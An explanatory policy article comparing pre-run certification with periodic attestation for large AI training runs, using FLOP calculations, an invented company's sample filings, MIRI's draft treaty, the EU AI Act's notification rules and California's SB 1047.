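# Authorizing AI training runs before launch or attesting to compliance afterwards

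## What would be certified before a training run, and what would be attested afterwards?

Pre-run certification and retrospective attestation are two ways an AI developer could account to a government for its large training runs. Under pre-run certification, an officer of the company signs a statement before each run starts, giving the run's size, purpose, place and dates. Under retrospective attestation, an officer signs a statement once a quarter or once a year that everything the company did in that period complied with the rules. Either could serve a treaty that limits how much computation anyone may put into training an AI model. No treaty with either duty is in force, but there are plenty of proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and verification schemes, of which four include approval by an authority before training and five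 include reporting of compute use.

### Training runs, and why compute is the measure

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is a computation that sets or changes those weights. Developers usually begin with small experiments, then do one long pre-training run on a huge body of text and other data, which gives the model its general abilities. They then add shorter rounds of post-training to sharpen particular skills. They do this work in data centers with thousands of AI chips, which are processors that specialize in doing many simple calculations in parallel.

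A run's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which chip makers rate in FLOP per second, because the abbreviations look alike.

A regulator worried about dangerous models would rather limit what the models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted an example treaty, argues that by the time anyone can test a dangerous model it may be too late to contain it, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Compute also leaves physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent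 scientists, points out that large-scale training needs big, detectable facilities, and that one company makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service, notes that outsiders can check hardware use without seeing a developer's secrets.

Compute is still only an imperfect proxy for ability. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a run of fixed size would in two years reach the ability that takes nine times as much compute today. Some late training steps also use very little compute relative to their effect. Erben and colleagues calculate that one such step for a model called Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of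 the compute used to train the original model, so a threshold on total compute would miss it.

### Counting the FLOP in a run

The arithmetic is short. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain the EU's AI Act to developers, use this formula:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, U is the utilization (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice), and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilization falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier steps. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models.

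A training run with a compute budget of 10^26 FLOP might use 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization. (Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, comes close to that speed in the common 16-bit number format.) Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). With 30,000 chips, that takes about 2,315 hours, or 96 days.

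This is a big undertaking. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's release price as $34,000, so 30,000 of them would cost about a billion dollars for the chips alone. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the power draw of 16 H100s at about 26 kilowatts with cooling. At that rate, 30,000 would draw close to 50 megawatts, as much as some 40,000 American households.

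The 96 days depend heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Chip-hours | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | 96 days |
| Utilization of 20% | 139 million | 193 days |
| Utilization of 60% | 46 million | 64 days |
| Chips running at twice the peak speed | 35 million | 48 days |
| 100,000 chips in place of 30,000 | 69 million | 29 days |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed with the more precise 16-bit numbers. So a declared peak speed means little unless the developer also names the number format.

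Cluster size matters even more. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured sites by how many copies of GPT-4's training they could complete in a month. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so at twenty copies a month, the largest site of December 2025 could do the example run in about a week. Lee expects one Microsoft site to complete more than 225 copies a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the example run to about 15 hours. Both times assume that a single run could use a whole site without losing efficiency, which is optimistic. Even so, the example is a long run on a modest cluster, and a developer with more chips would leave an authority much less time to react.

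Training compute of 10^26 FLOP is also no longer the frontier. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses a database in which the first model above that level is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious case and 80 in its aggressive one.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers count compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples they discard. They exclude safety testing and failed experiments. Post-training by the same developer counts towards the same model's total. The guidelines also accept an error of 30% either way. For the example run, that means anywhere from 67 to 125 days on the same chips, so a reviewer should not read too much into a run that finishes three weeks late.

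Developers can check the result with a second formula. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights and 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations, since a large gap between them would suggest that one of the inputs is wrong.

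### The two instruments

With no treaty text to copy, the comparison below is a plain version of each system. Negotiators could change any row.

| | Pre-run certificate | Retrospective attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An officer in charge of the run | An officer who answers for the whole company |
| When | Before each run starts | On a fixed date after each quarter or year |
| About what | One named run: compute budget, purpose, place, dates | All training in the period |
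| If the officer refuses | The run may not lawfully start | The company is in default, and the authority has a reason to investigate |
| If the statement is false | The authority may still be able to stop the run | The authority can punish the company and the officer, but the model already exists |

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what companies could disclose voluntarily, and its list is a good starting point for the contents of a certificate. The list includes the expected start and end dates, expected compute, the training data, the location and ownership of the computing cluster, the model's expected capability, security measures, and who will test the model. Belfield argues that disclosure would add little work, because a company about to spend a large sum on a run already has all of this information.

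Here is a short certificate for the example run, from an invented company under an invented treaty with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

> **Pre-run certificate.** I am the chief technology officer of Halden Models. I certify that the company plans to start training run HM-7 on 1 March 2027 and expects to finish it about 5 June 2027. The run will use 30,000 chips at the company's Halden data center. Its compute budget is 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its purpose is to pre-train a general-purpose language model. The run has not started.
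> *Signed 8 February 2027*

And here is an annual attestation from the same company:

> **Attestation for 1 January to 31 December 2027.** I am the chief executive of Halden Models. I attest that in this period the company and its subsidiaries carried out one training run above 10^25 FLOP, namely HM-7, which used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. They carried out no other run above that threshold, on their own chips or on rented ones. All of their training complied with the treaty rules.
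> *Signed 31 January 2028*

The certificate consists mostly of plans. The attestation gives a measured total, but it arrives almost eight months after the run ended. It also includes the sentence "They carried out no other run," which has no counterpart in the certificate.

### Notifying, certifying and obtaining authorization

People often conflate notification, certification and authorization when they discuss filings before a training run. Notification means informing an authority, whose consent the developer does not need. Certification means that a named person signs a statement and answers for its truth. Authorization means getting consent, without which the run may not start. A pre-run filing may involve one or more of these, so a proposal that calls only for "pre-run reporting" leaves open whether anyone could refuse permission for the run.

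EU law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines expect the developer to estimate the model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The notice can therefore come before training ends, and sometimes before it begins, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require explicit approval before runs above a lower threshold could start.

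A certificate can accompany either a notice or an application for authorization. If Halden's certificate is a signed notice, the company starts on 1 March whatever the authority thinks of it, but if it is the signed part of an application, the company waits. The officer could face the same liability for a false statement in both cases, while the authority's power to stop the run would be quite different. An attestation can inform the authority and certify facts, but it comes too late to obtain authorization for the training it covers.

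A requirement to give notice can work in practice much like a requirement to get consent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training, and the companies that rent out computing power check for that notice before granting access. No official has to approve the training run, but a developer that depends on rented chips cannot get them without filing. The check would not stop a developer with its own data center from training without filing.

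### One run, or everything

Suppose that Halden Models secretly trains a second large model in a data center it rents through a subsidiary. If the system requires only pre-run certificates, the company files nothing about that run, and its certificate for HM-7 remains true. The company has broken its duty to file, and a court might punish that severely, but no officer has signed a false statement. Requiring authorization as well would not change this, since a developer that hides a run would not ask for permission either.

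Under annual attestation, a senior officer of the same company must sign a statement on 31 January that it made no other run. The officer can sign falsely, refuse and draw attention, or disclose the run. The main difference between the two instruments is that a developer can hide a run from a certificate system by staying silent, but has to sign a false statement to hide it from an attestation system.

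Arms-control specialists make a related distinction between completeness and correctness. For Parshall, completeness means that the declarations account for all the chips that could train a model, and correctness means that the declared chips do what their owner declared. Applied to training runs, a set of pre-run certificates can be correct but leave out many runs, whereas an officer who signs an attestation also vouches that no runs are left out.

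An attestation covers more than a pre-run certificate because of its broad wording and fixed due date, not only because it is signed after training. A treaty could give the certificate some of the same reach by adding the line "The company has no other run above the threshold in progress," which would cover far more than the named run. But a developer signs a certificate only when it chooses to declare a run, so one that declares nothing never has to sign that statement. An attestation is due whether or not there is anything to report, and a company with no large runs would have to sign a nil declaration, a statement that it had nothing to declare. A fixed due date is hard to build into a form that developers file run by run.

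A false signature does not by itself reveal a violation. Prosecutors can use it once other evidence turns up, and it may deter an officer who expects that to happen, but the Scientific Advisory Board is clear that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The asymmetry also applies only to developers that the national authority already knows about, since a group that never registered would sign neither form.

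## How would authorization before a run work?

An authorization system deals with the runs that developers declare. For each one, officials have to read a plan, decide whether to allow it, watch for departures from it and close the file when the run ends. MIRI has drafted a procedure for most of this as Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Article sorts training runs into three bands:

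| Training compute | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Have the run reported before it starts, wait for approval, and accept monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Refrain from training |

For post-training, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. MIRI chose the lowest limit so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, since 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach it.

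Halden Models, the invented company from the examples above, could never get its 10^26 FLOP run approved under these limits, because it is 100 times too large. MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks), so it deliberately set the ban below today's frontier. On Halden's 30,000 chips, the largest run that Article IV allows would take about 23 hours, and the smallest one that needs approval would take 14 minutes. Monitors can't do much in 14 minutes, so nearly all the control has to come before a run starts. Negotiators could use the same procedure with a higher limit, though. The rest of this example assumes that Halden's treaty requires approval for any run above 10^25 FLOP and has no ban.

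### What the filing contains

Belfield wrote his list of pre-training information with a voluntary pledge in mind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments where they could not publish them. The list has eight items, and most would be useful to someone deciding whether a run may start:

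| Information | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Planning tests for when the model is ready |
| Expected compute | Seeing which thresholds the run will cross |
| Description of the training data | Spotting risky material, such as biological sequences, and checking protection against tampering |
| Expected capability and risk level | Learning whether the company expects to reach a danger level in its own safety policy |
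| Plan for monitoring during training | Judging whether the company would notice unexpected abilities |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the cluster | Knowing who is responsible, and whether the site could do the run |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Judging how easily someone could steal or sabotage the model |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Judging whether the testing is serious |

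Belfield points out that the declared dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent. Researchers have measured how performance depends on compute and data, so a company that declares a huge run on a small dataset, or a huge run with modest expected capability, would need to explain the mismatch. Comparing the four figures catches mistakes and careless lies, but a careful liar can make them agree.

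Companies may object that rivals could use the dates to guess when a model will be released, or the compute to guess costs. Belfield proposes separating what the public sees from what the government sees, and weighing the commercial harm of publishing each item against the benefit to society. For example, a company might announce only that its security meets its commitments, but tell its government which security level it has reached. Belfield also argues that giving commercial information to a government, rather than privately to a few competitors, should not raise antitrust concerns. Companies usually publish the names of outside testers after training anyway, so those are hardly secret.

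MIRI's draft requires a much fuller report, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Officials may also ask for any other documents. With the code, a reviewer can check how the model will learn, which they couldn't find out from any of Belfield's items. Officials can read the material at the training facility or through an approved secure channel. A log records who saw what, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.

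Belfield's answer on secrets relies on a company trusting its own government, so it does not apply to MIRI's draft, under which the treaty body passes information about declared runs to both the United States and China. Companies in each country would have to expect the other country's officials to learn about their training methods. The draft reduces the harm somewhat by allowing only methods on an approved list, so the code should contain few secret algorithms. The engineering and the data could still be very valuable to a competitor, and MIRI acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

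For a treaty that allows frontier training, a compromise seems better. Halden would file its signed certificate with Belfield's eight items attached, and keep the code at the data center, where its own government's officials could inspect it. That would give reviewers less assurance than MIRI wants, but a frontier company seems very unlikely to accept more.

### Approval by silence or in writing

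MIRI has published two versions of the approval step, which treat an unanswered filing in opposite ways. The older version, *Article IV*, is a draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives a new international agency 30 days to respond to a filing, which is approved if the agency doesn't respond. The agency can extend this period without limit by giving notice that it needs more time, but a state can appeal to the agency's director or executive council against excessive delay.

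This is a weak form of tacit approval. An agency that dislikes a run can keep asking for more time instead of refusing it, so the deadline only protects developers from an agency that neglects their application.

The full text of November 2025 requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be present at the training facility and to approve the run in writing before it starts. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. The full text has no 30-day rule. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, again requires approval from both countries' inspectors on site, so the 30-day rule is no longer MIRI's proposal.

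The change gives two governments a veto over every sizable training run in every member state. A laboratory in Paris would need signatures from both an American inspector and a Chinese inspector. Article IV sets no deadline for their answer, and its only criteria for their decision are the list of techniques and access to the data.

The two versions would treat Halden's filing differently if the agency did not respond. The company signed its certificate on 8 February 2027 and planned to start on 1 March, 21 days later. Under the 30-day rule, it would have to wait until 10 March. If written approval were required, it could not start at all. Under either version, Halden filed too late to count on its planned start date, so a treaty should set a minimum notice period at least as long as the review.

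The better default depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty aims to stop AI from advancing, as MIRI's does, delay does little harm to that aim, so requiring written approval makes sense. Under a treaty that permits frontier runs, waiting could be expensive for developers, and an understaffed authority could unintentionally halt the industry. A fixed review period, with one extension for stated reasons, would force the authority to decide. But silence should not count as approval for the largest runs, because a backlog is most likely when many developers want to start large runs at once.

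*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which contains the complete older version, describes its numbers, including the 30 days, as best guesses that need further study. Reviewers would need far less time to check Halden's arithmetic than to review its training code and data, so the right period depends on how much the filing contains.

### Notification in the European Union

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but no EU body approves the training run. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger that could spread widely through the EU. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest.

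Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also contain the compute formula above, the two weeks begin when the developer estimates, before pre-training, that the model's compute will be above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking actual and expected compute, during training and for as long as the model exists, and notify if the forecast rises above it.

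The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it. The European Commission's guidelines do not list the run's purpose, dates or location among these details. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that developers send the notice through EU SEND, an online platform for confidential documents, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

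The two-week notification period can easily end after training has started. Suppose Halden completes its estimate on 28 February and starts training the next day. It has until 14 March to notify the Commission. At its planned speed, the model passes 10^25 FLOP on 10 March, so Halden could notify the Commission four days after crossing the threshold and still meet the deadline. The largest data center of December 2025 could do the whole 10^26 FLOP run in about a week, so training there would already be over by the deadline. The requirement to notify "without delay" should prevent this if the company acts honestly, but the Commission would have to show that the company needlessly delayed.

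Officials decide only the model's legal status. A developer can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and support this with actual or forecast test results. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and hears the developer before rejecting it. It will not accept the argument that planned safety measures make the model harmless. While the Commission decides, the developer can continue training but must still meet its legal duties.

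The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Even with these powers, the notice is still not an application for permission.

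The European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

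Notification could also be a step toward authorization. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first notify each other before major training runs, and only later negotiate limits they could verify. The early notices would give both sides practice with the paperwork and calculations before anyone had the power to refuse a run.

### Changes, pauses and overruns

Suppose the authority approves HM-7 on 26 February and Halden starts on time. Few runs of 96 days go exactly to plan. Chips fail, engineers adjust settings and the model sometimes learns better or worse than expected. The authority would get many trivial requests if it had to approve every change, but its approval would mean little if developers could change anything.

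MIRI's solution is to approve a set of small changes along with the run. The developer can make any of them without asking, and the treaty body gets a report each time. Article IV has no separate procedure for bigger changes, so a treaty would need to add one. For Halden, the list might include replacing broken chips, adjusting how fast the model learns and slightly changing the mix of training data. Moving to a second data center, adding a new kind of data or raising the compute budget would require an amended, newly signed certificate and consent before the change takes effect.

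Stopping to wait for that consent is technically easy. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at one moment, and can resume from the latest one. MIRI also relies on checkpoints for monitoring. The treaty body can ask for them during the run, and for the final model. If it finds worrying abilities or behavior, it can order a pause to a single run or a whole class of runs until it judges that training can safely continue.

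A state that discovers an unreported run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the treaty body's approval. A developer that failed to file by mistake can therefore seek approval to resume after the interruption. A developer that hid a run and got caught could do the same, so a treaty would also need penalties for deliberate concealment.

Overruns are harder, because a run can exceed its compute budget without anyone deciding that it should. Halden planned for its chips to achieve 40% of their peak speed. If they achieve 44% with the same chips and dates, the run uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and passes its certified budget on about 27 May. Halden would know its real utilization within days of starting, so it could tell the authority in March.

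EU law has no rule for this case, since a developer does not need permission to exceed an estimate. MIRI's draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, with no stated margin for error. If actual compute can exceed an estimate by 30%, the error the Commission tolerates, a developer would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP to be sure of staying legal.

A certificate system needs some tolerance, but 30% is far too much for large runs. For HM-7, it would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Halden could use that much compute to train another model on the same cluster and report the compute as part of HM-7. Even a 10% overrun equals the filing threshold in Halden's treaty. The tolerance should be a fixed amount of compute, well below the threshold, and anything above it should require an amendment with supporting records. Halden could easily explain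 its extra 10% with its utilization logs.

### The close-out report

Article IV of MIRI's draft ends with the treaty body's right to request the final model and does not require a close-out report. EU developers must keep their documentation up to date for as long as a model is in use, but Article 52 does not require them to compare the result with the estimate they submitted. Belfield comes closer to the idea of a close-out report by suggesting that the public could check, after training, whether a company tested its model as it had promised.

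A close-out report would extend that comparison to the entire certificate. Here is one for HM-7:

> **Close-out report for run HM-7.** The run started on 1 March 2027 and ended on 5 June 2027. It used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, against a certified budget of 1.0 × 10^26, because the chips reached 44% utilization instead of 40%. The authority approved an amended budget on 22 March. The company resumed the run from a checkpoint four times after equipment failures. It made two other changes, both from the approved list. It has kept the final weights and six checkpoints at the Halden data center.
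> *Signed 19 June 2027*

The authority now has a measured total more than seven months before it would receive the annual attestation. It also knows where each copy of the model is, which will matter if Halden later trains one further.

The close-out report also has a due date, unlike the certificate. Halden said it expected to finish about 5 June, so if the treaty allows two weeks for the report and nothing has arrived by the end of June, an official can call Halden. The overdue report shows up in the authority's own list of open files, where a missing certificate would not appear.

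### What counts as one run

All of these steps assume that the developer and the authority agree on what counts as "the run". Suppose Halden pre-trains another model, HM-8, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. If these are two runs, both are below the 10^25 threshold and Halden files nothing, but if they are one run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Halden needs consent before pre-training starts.

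EU developers have to add up all the training steps that go into a model. The Commission's guidelines define a model broadly because developers build models through repeated, overlapping steps, which makes it difficult to tell where one model stops and another begins. Under this definition, a model starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after its release.

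MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches in which a developer trains many trial versions to find the best settings. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is any training after a model's pre-training.

MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. If its treaty added up compute over a model's whole life, as the EU does, all of these models would already be over the limit, and even the smallest further adjustment would be illegal. Nobody could enforce such a rule, because many developers have published their models' weights. MIRI therefore starts the count at zero for old models and bans only large modifications. The EU does not have this problem, because it bans nothing at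 10^25 FLOP and uses the threshold only to identify large models.

The two approaches give different answers in most of the awkward cases:

| Case | EU guidelines | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Adds to the model's total | Separate run with a lower limit |
| Restart from a checkpoint after a failure | Same model | Unclear whether it is the old run or a new one |
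| Smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | Part of the larger model's life | Probably a new pre-training run |
| Weekly updates after release | Same model, with no end date | Many small runs |
| Large modification by another company | New developer takes on duties above a set share of the original compute | Post-training run like any other |

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the share for modifications by another company as one third of the original model's training compute. Another company could therefore modify HM-7 using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, again more than GPT-4's whole training, before it passed that threshold. The threshold may be reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation, but a treaty that limits training could not ignore so much compute just because a second company used it.

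Counting each run separately leaves a different gap. Under a literal reading of MIRI's draft, a developer could train an old model a hundred times in succession, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Each run would be below the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold, but together they would use nine times the compute that the draft allows for post-training. On Halden's cluster, the series would take about 21 hours. The chip monitoring that MIRI proposes elsewhere in the treaty might expose this, and inspectors would surely call it one run. But the definition should settle the matter before a dispute arises, and MIRI admits that FLOP accounting still has ambiguities.

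Developers could also get around the lower limit through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student starts with fresh weights, so its training looks like pre-training under MIRI's definitions. A developer could then use up to 10^24 FLOP to distill an old model, with the inspectors' approval, but only 10^23 to fine-tune it. The EU is stricter. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines cover smaller variants whenever the larger model behind them met the test. The EU's total also includes compute for private synthetic data, so it counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs.

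If Halden restarts from yesterday's checkpoint with the same plan, that should count as the same run. The authority should still count the compute used on each lost day, about 10^24 FLOP, even though the final model gained nothing from it, because a day of lost training looks the same in power meter readings and chip logs as a day spent training something else. If Halden discards its weights and starts from scratch, it should file a new certificate.

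Even the start of a run can be hard to define. The EU guidelines place it at the large pre-training run, after any smaller experiments. But Halden might spend weeks using part of its compute budget to generate synthetic data before it updates any weights. The certificate should therefore state how much compute the company has already used.

A treaty could combine the EU's cumulative count of compute with MIRI's fresh start. A run would begin with the first change to the weights and include all training that builds on those weights, until the close-out report. The count would then return to zero, but all further training of the model, however it was divided into runs, would count towards a lower threshold, and the developer would have to file again before passing it. If that threshold were 10^24 FLOP and Halden updated HM-7 every week with 5 × 10^22, it would file about every 20 weeks. For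 a distilled model, the certificate would name the teacher and include the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs.

This rule follows a model's ancestry, and a model can have several direct ancestors because developers can merge the weights of several models into one. Adding up all the ancestors' compute would sometimes count the same training twice, while counting only the ancestor with the most compute would let a developer split a big run into parallel parts and merge them at the end. For a treaty that limits training, double counting is the safer mistake, as long as the developer can show the authority which parts overlap.

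## How would periodic attestation of past activity work?

A company prepares an attestation after each quarter or year ends, whereas it seeks a pre-run certificate when somebody wants to begin a project. It has a few weeks after the period ends to find out what all of its teams did with all of its chips, and then one officer signs for the result.

Executives of American public companies have done something similar since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that bring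 them information from the rest of the company. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the violation is willful.

The duty to maintain controls is the part most worth copying, because no chief executive can personally check thousands of invoices or training jobs. But financial accounting has established standards, and public companies hire outside auditors to check their accounts. Compute accounting has much less of either, so an officer who attests to training runs would be relying on records kept by newer and less reliable methods.

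### From the end of the period to the signature

Suppose Halden's treaty requires an attestation for each calendar year by the end of the following January. All companies should use the same dates. If each used its own financial year, Halden and a cloud company that rents chips to it could report the same run in different years, and officials would struggle to compare the two filings.

The company's staff then collect records. Research teams have lists of training jobs, data centers have logs of chip use, and the finance department has invoices for rented chips. Comparing these records is important because the logs can reveal jobs that a team left off its list, and the invoices can reveal chips that a subsidiary rented elsewhere.

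Halden's 30,000 chips provide about 263 million chip-hours a year. HM-7 used 69 million of them, which leaves about 193 million for serving users, small experiments and idle time. A run at the treaty's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, so the remaining chip-hours are enough for 27 such runs. To rule out even one from the chip logs alone, the staff would have to account for more than 97% of the year's chip-hours.

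Next, the head of each team confirms the team's part of the record to the officer who will sign the attestation. These internal sign-offs can all be true when the attestation is still false. Suppose Halden also trained HM-8 that year, and its pre-training and reinforcement learning exceeded the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only when added together. The head of each team truthfully confirms that the team did nothing above the threshold, but if the treaty counts both stages as one run, the attestation is false. To catch this, someone has to add up the compute by model instead of by team.

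The officer should also explain how they checked. California's SB 1047, a bill whose history appears below, is a good model. It required the signing officer to describe the materials they reviewed and the tests behind the statement, and to name any outside parties they relied on. With that description, an official can see whether the officer compared chip logs with invoices or only read a one-page summary.

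A short deadline gives the authority fresher information but leaves less time to reconcile the records. The largest American public companies have 40 days to file quarterly accounts and 60 days to file annual ones. The US Commerce Department once proposed 15 days for reports on AI training. That seems feasible for a list of large runs but tight for a signed statement that the list is complete.

A company has to keep the evidence after it files an attestation. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their safety protocols and audit reports for as long as a model was available, plus five years. That rule would work poorly for attestations about training, because a model that is never released has no period of availability. A treaty should require companies to keep both the raw chip logs and the summaries for a fixed number of years after signing the attestation.

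Companies will also find mistakes in attestations they have already filed. If Halden discovers in March that a subsidiary's run belonged in January's attestation, it should file a correction within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. The treaty could be more lenient about a prompt correction that arrives before the authority starts asking questions. Otherwise, an officer who discovers an honest error has a reason to keep quiet about it.

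### Which runs fall within the period

Halden's sample attestation covers the runs that the company "carried out" in 2027. That is clear enough for HM-7, which began in March and ended in June. But suppose Halden starts another run of the same size and speed, HM-9, on 27 December 2027. It passes 10^25 FLOP on 5 January 2028 and finishes on 1 April. If attestations are due a month after each period ends, the date on which the authority first hears of HM-9 depends on the verb in the treaty:

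| The attestation covers runs that | Under quarterly attestation | Under annual attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Began in the period | 31 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 |
| Crossed the threshold in the period | 30 April 2028 | 31 January 2029 |
| Finished in the period | 31 July 2028 | 31 January 2029 |

The word "began" gives the earliest report, but it can miss a run that a company extends past the threshold in a later year. On 31 December, HM-9 has used only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, so Halden has to classify it by its plans. Suppose a company starts a run in December 2027 with a real budget of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then extends it to 2 × 10^25 in February. The company can leave the run out of both years' attestations and still be accurate, because the 2027 budget was below the threshold and the run did not begin in 2028.

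The word "finished" has a worse problem, because a company can put off finishing. It could keep adjusting a model every week and say that training continues. It could also abandon a run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and argue that the run never finished, even though it still has the weights.

If each attestation must list the runs that "crossed the threshold" during the period it covers, every large run is reported exactly once. A company could therefore report a run that had just passed 10^25 FLOP and then continue it to 10^27 without mentioning it in a later attestation.

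Treaty drafters can avoid choosing among these verbs by modeling the attestation on a bank statement. It would list every run that did any training during the period and either has passed the threshold or is one the company expects to pass it. For each run, it would give the total compute at the start and end of the period. HM-9 would appear in the attestation for the last quarter of 2027 with a closing total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The next attestation would open with the same figure and close just under 10^26. An official could see at once if an opening total differed from the previous closing total, or if a run dropped off the list without a close-out report.

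The wording also determines whose runs count. Halden's attestation covers runs by the company and its subsidiaries, on chips they own or rent. It does not cover a joint venture in which Halden owns half the shares, or a contractor that trains a model for Halden on the contractor's own chips. It is unclear whether it covers a customer that trains a model in Halden's data center. Adding "or by anyone else on the company's behalf" would cover the contractor. For customers, the treaty would do better to require both parties to attest, the host to the chip-hours it sold and the customer to how it used them.

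### What happened to SB 1047

California came close to putting an annual officer's signature into AI law. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from very large AI models. It applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and later drafts added that the compute had to cost more than $100 million. Legislators rewrote the signature requirement several times in five months:

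| Version | Signed before training | Signed every year | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Certificate under penalty of perjury, if the developer claimed the model would be safe | Certification of compliance, for other covered models | Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July 2024 | Nothing | Certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Frontier Model Division |
| Final, August 2024 | Nothing | Statement of compliance | Attorney General |

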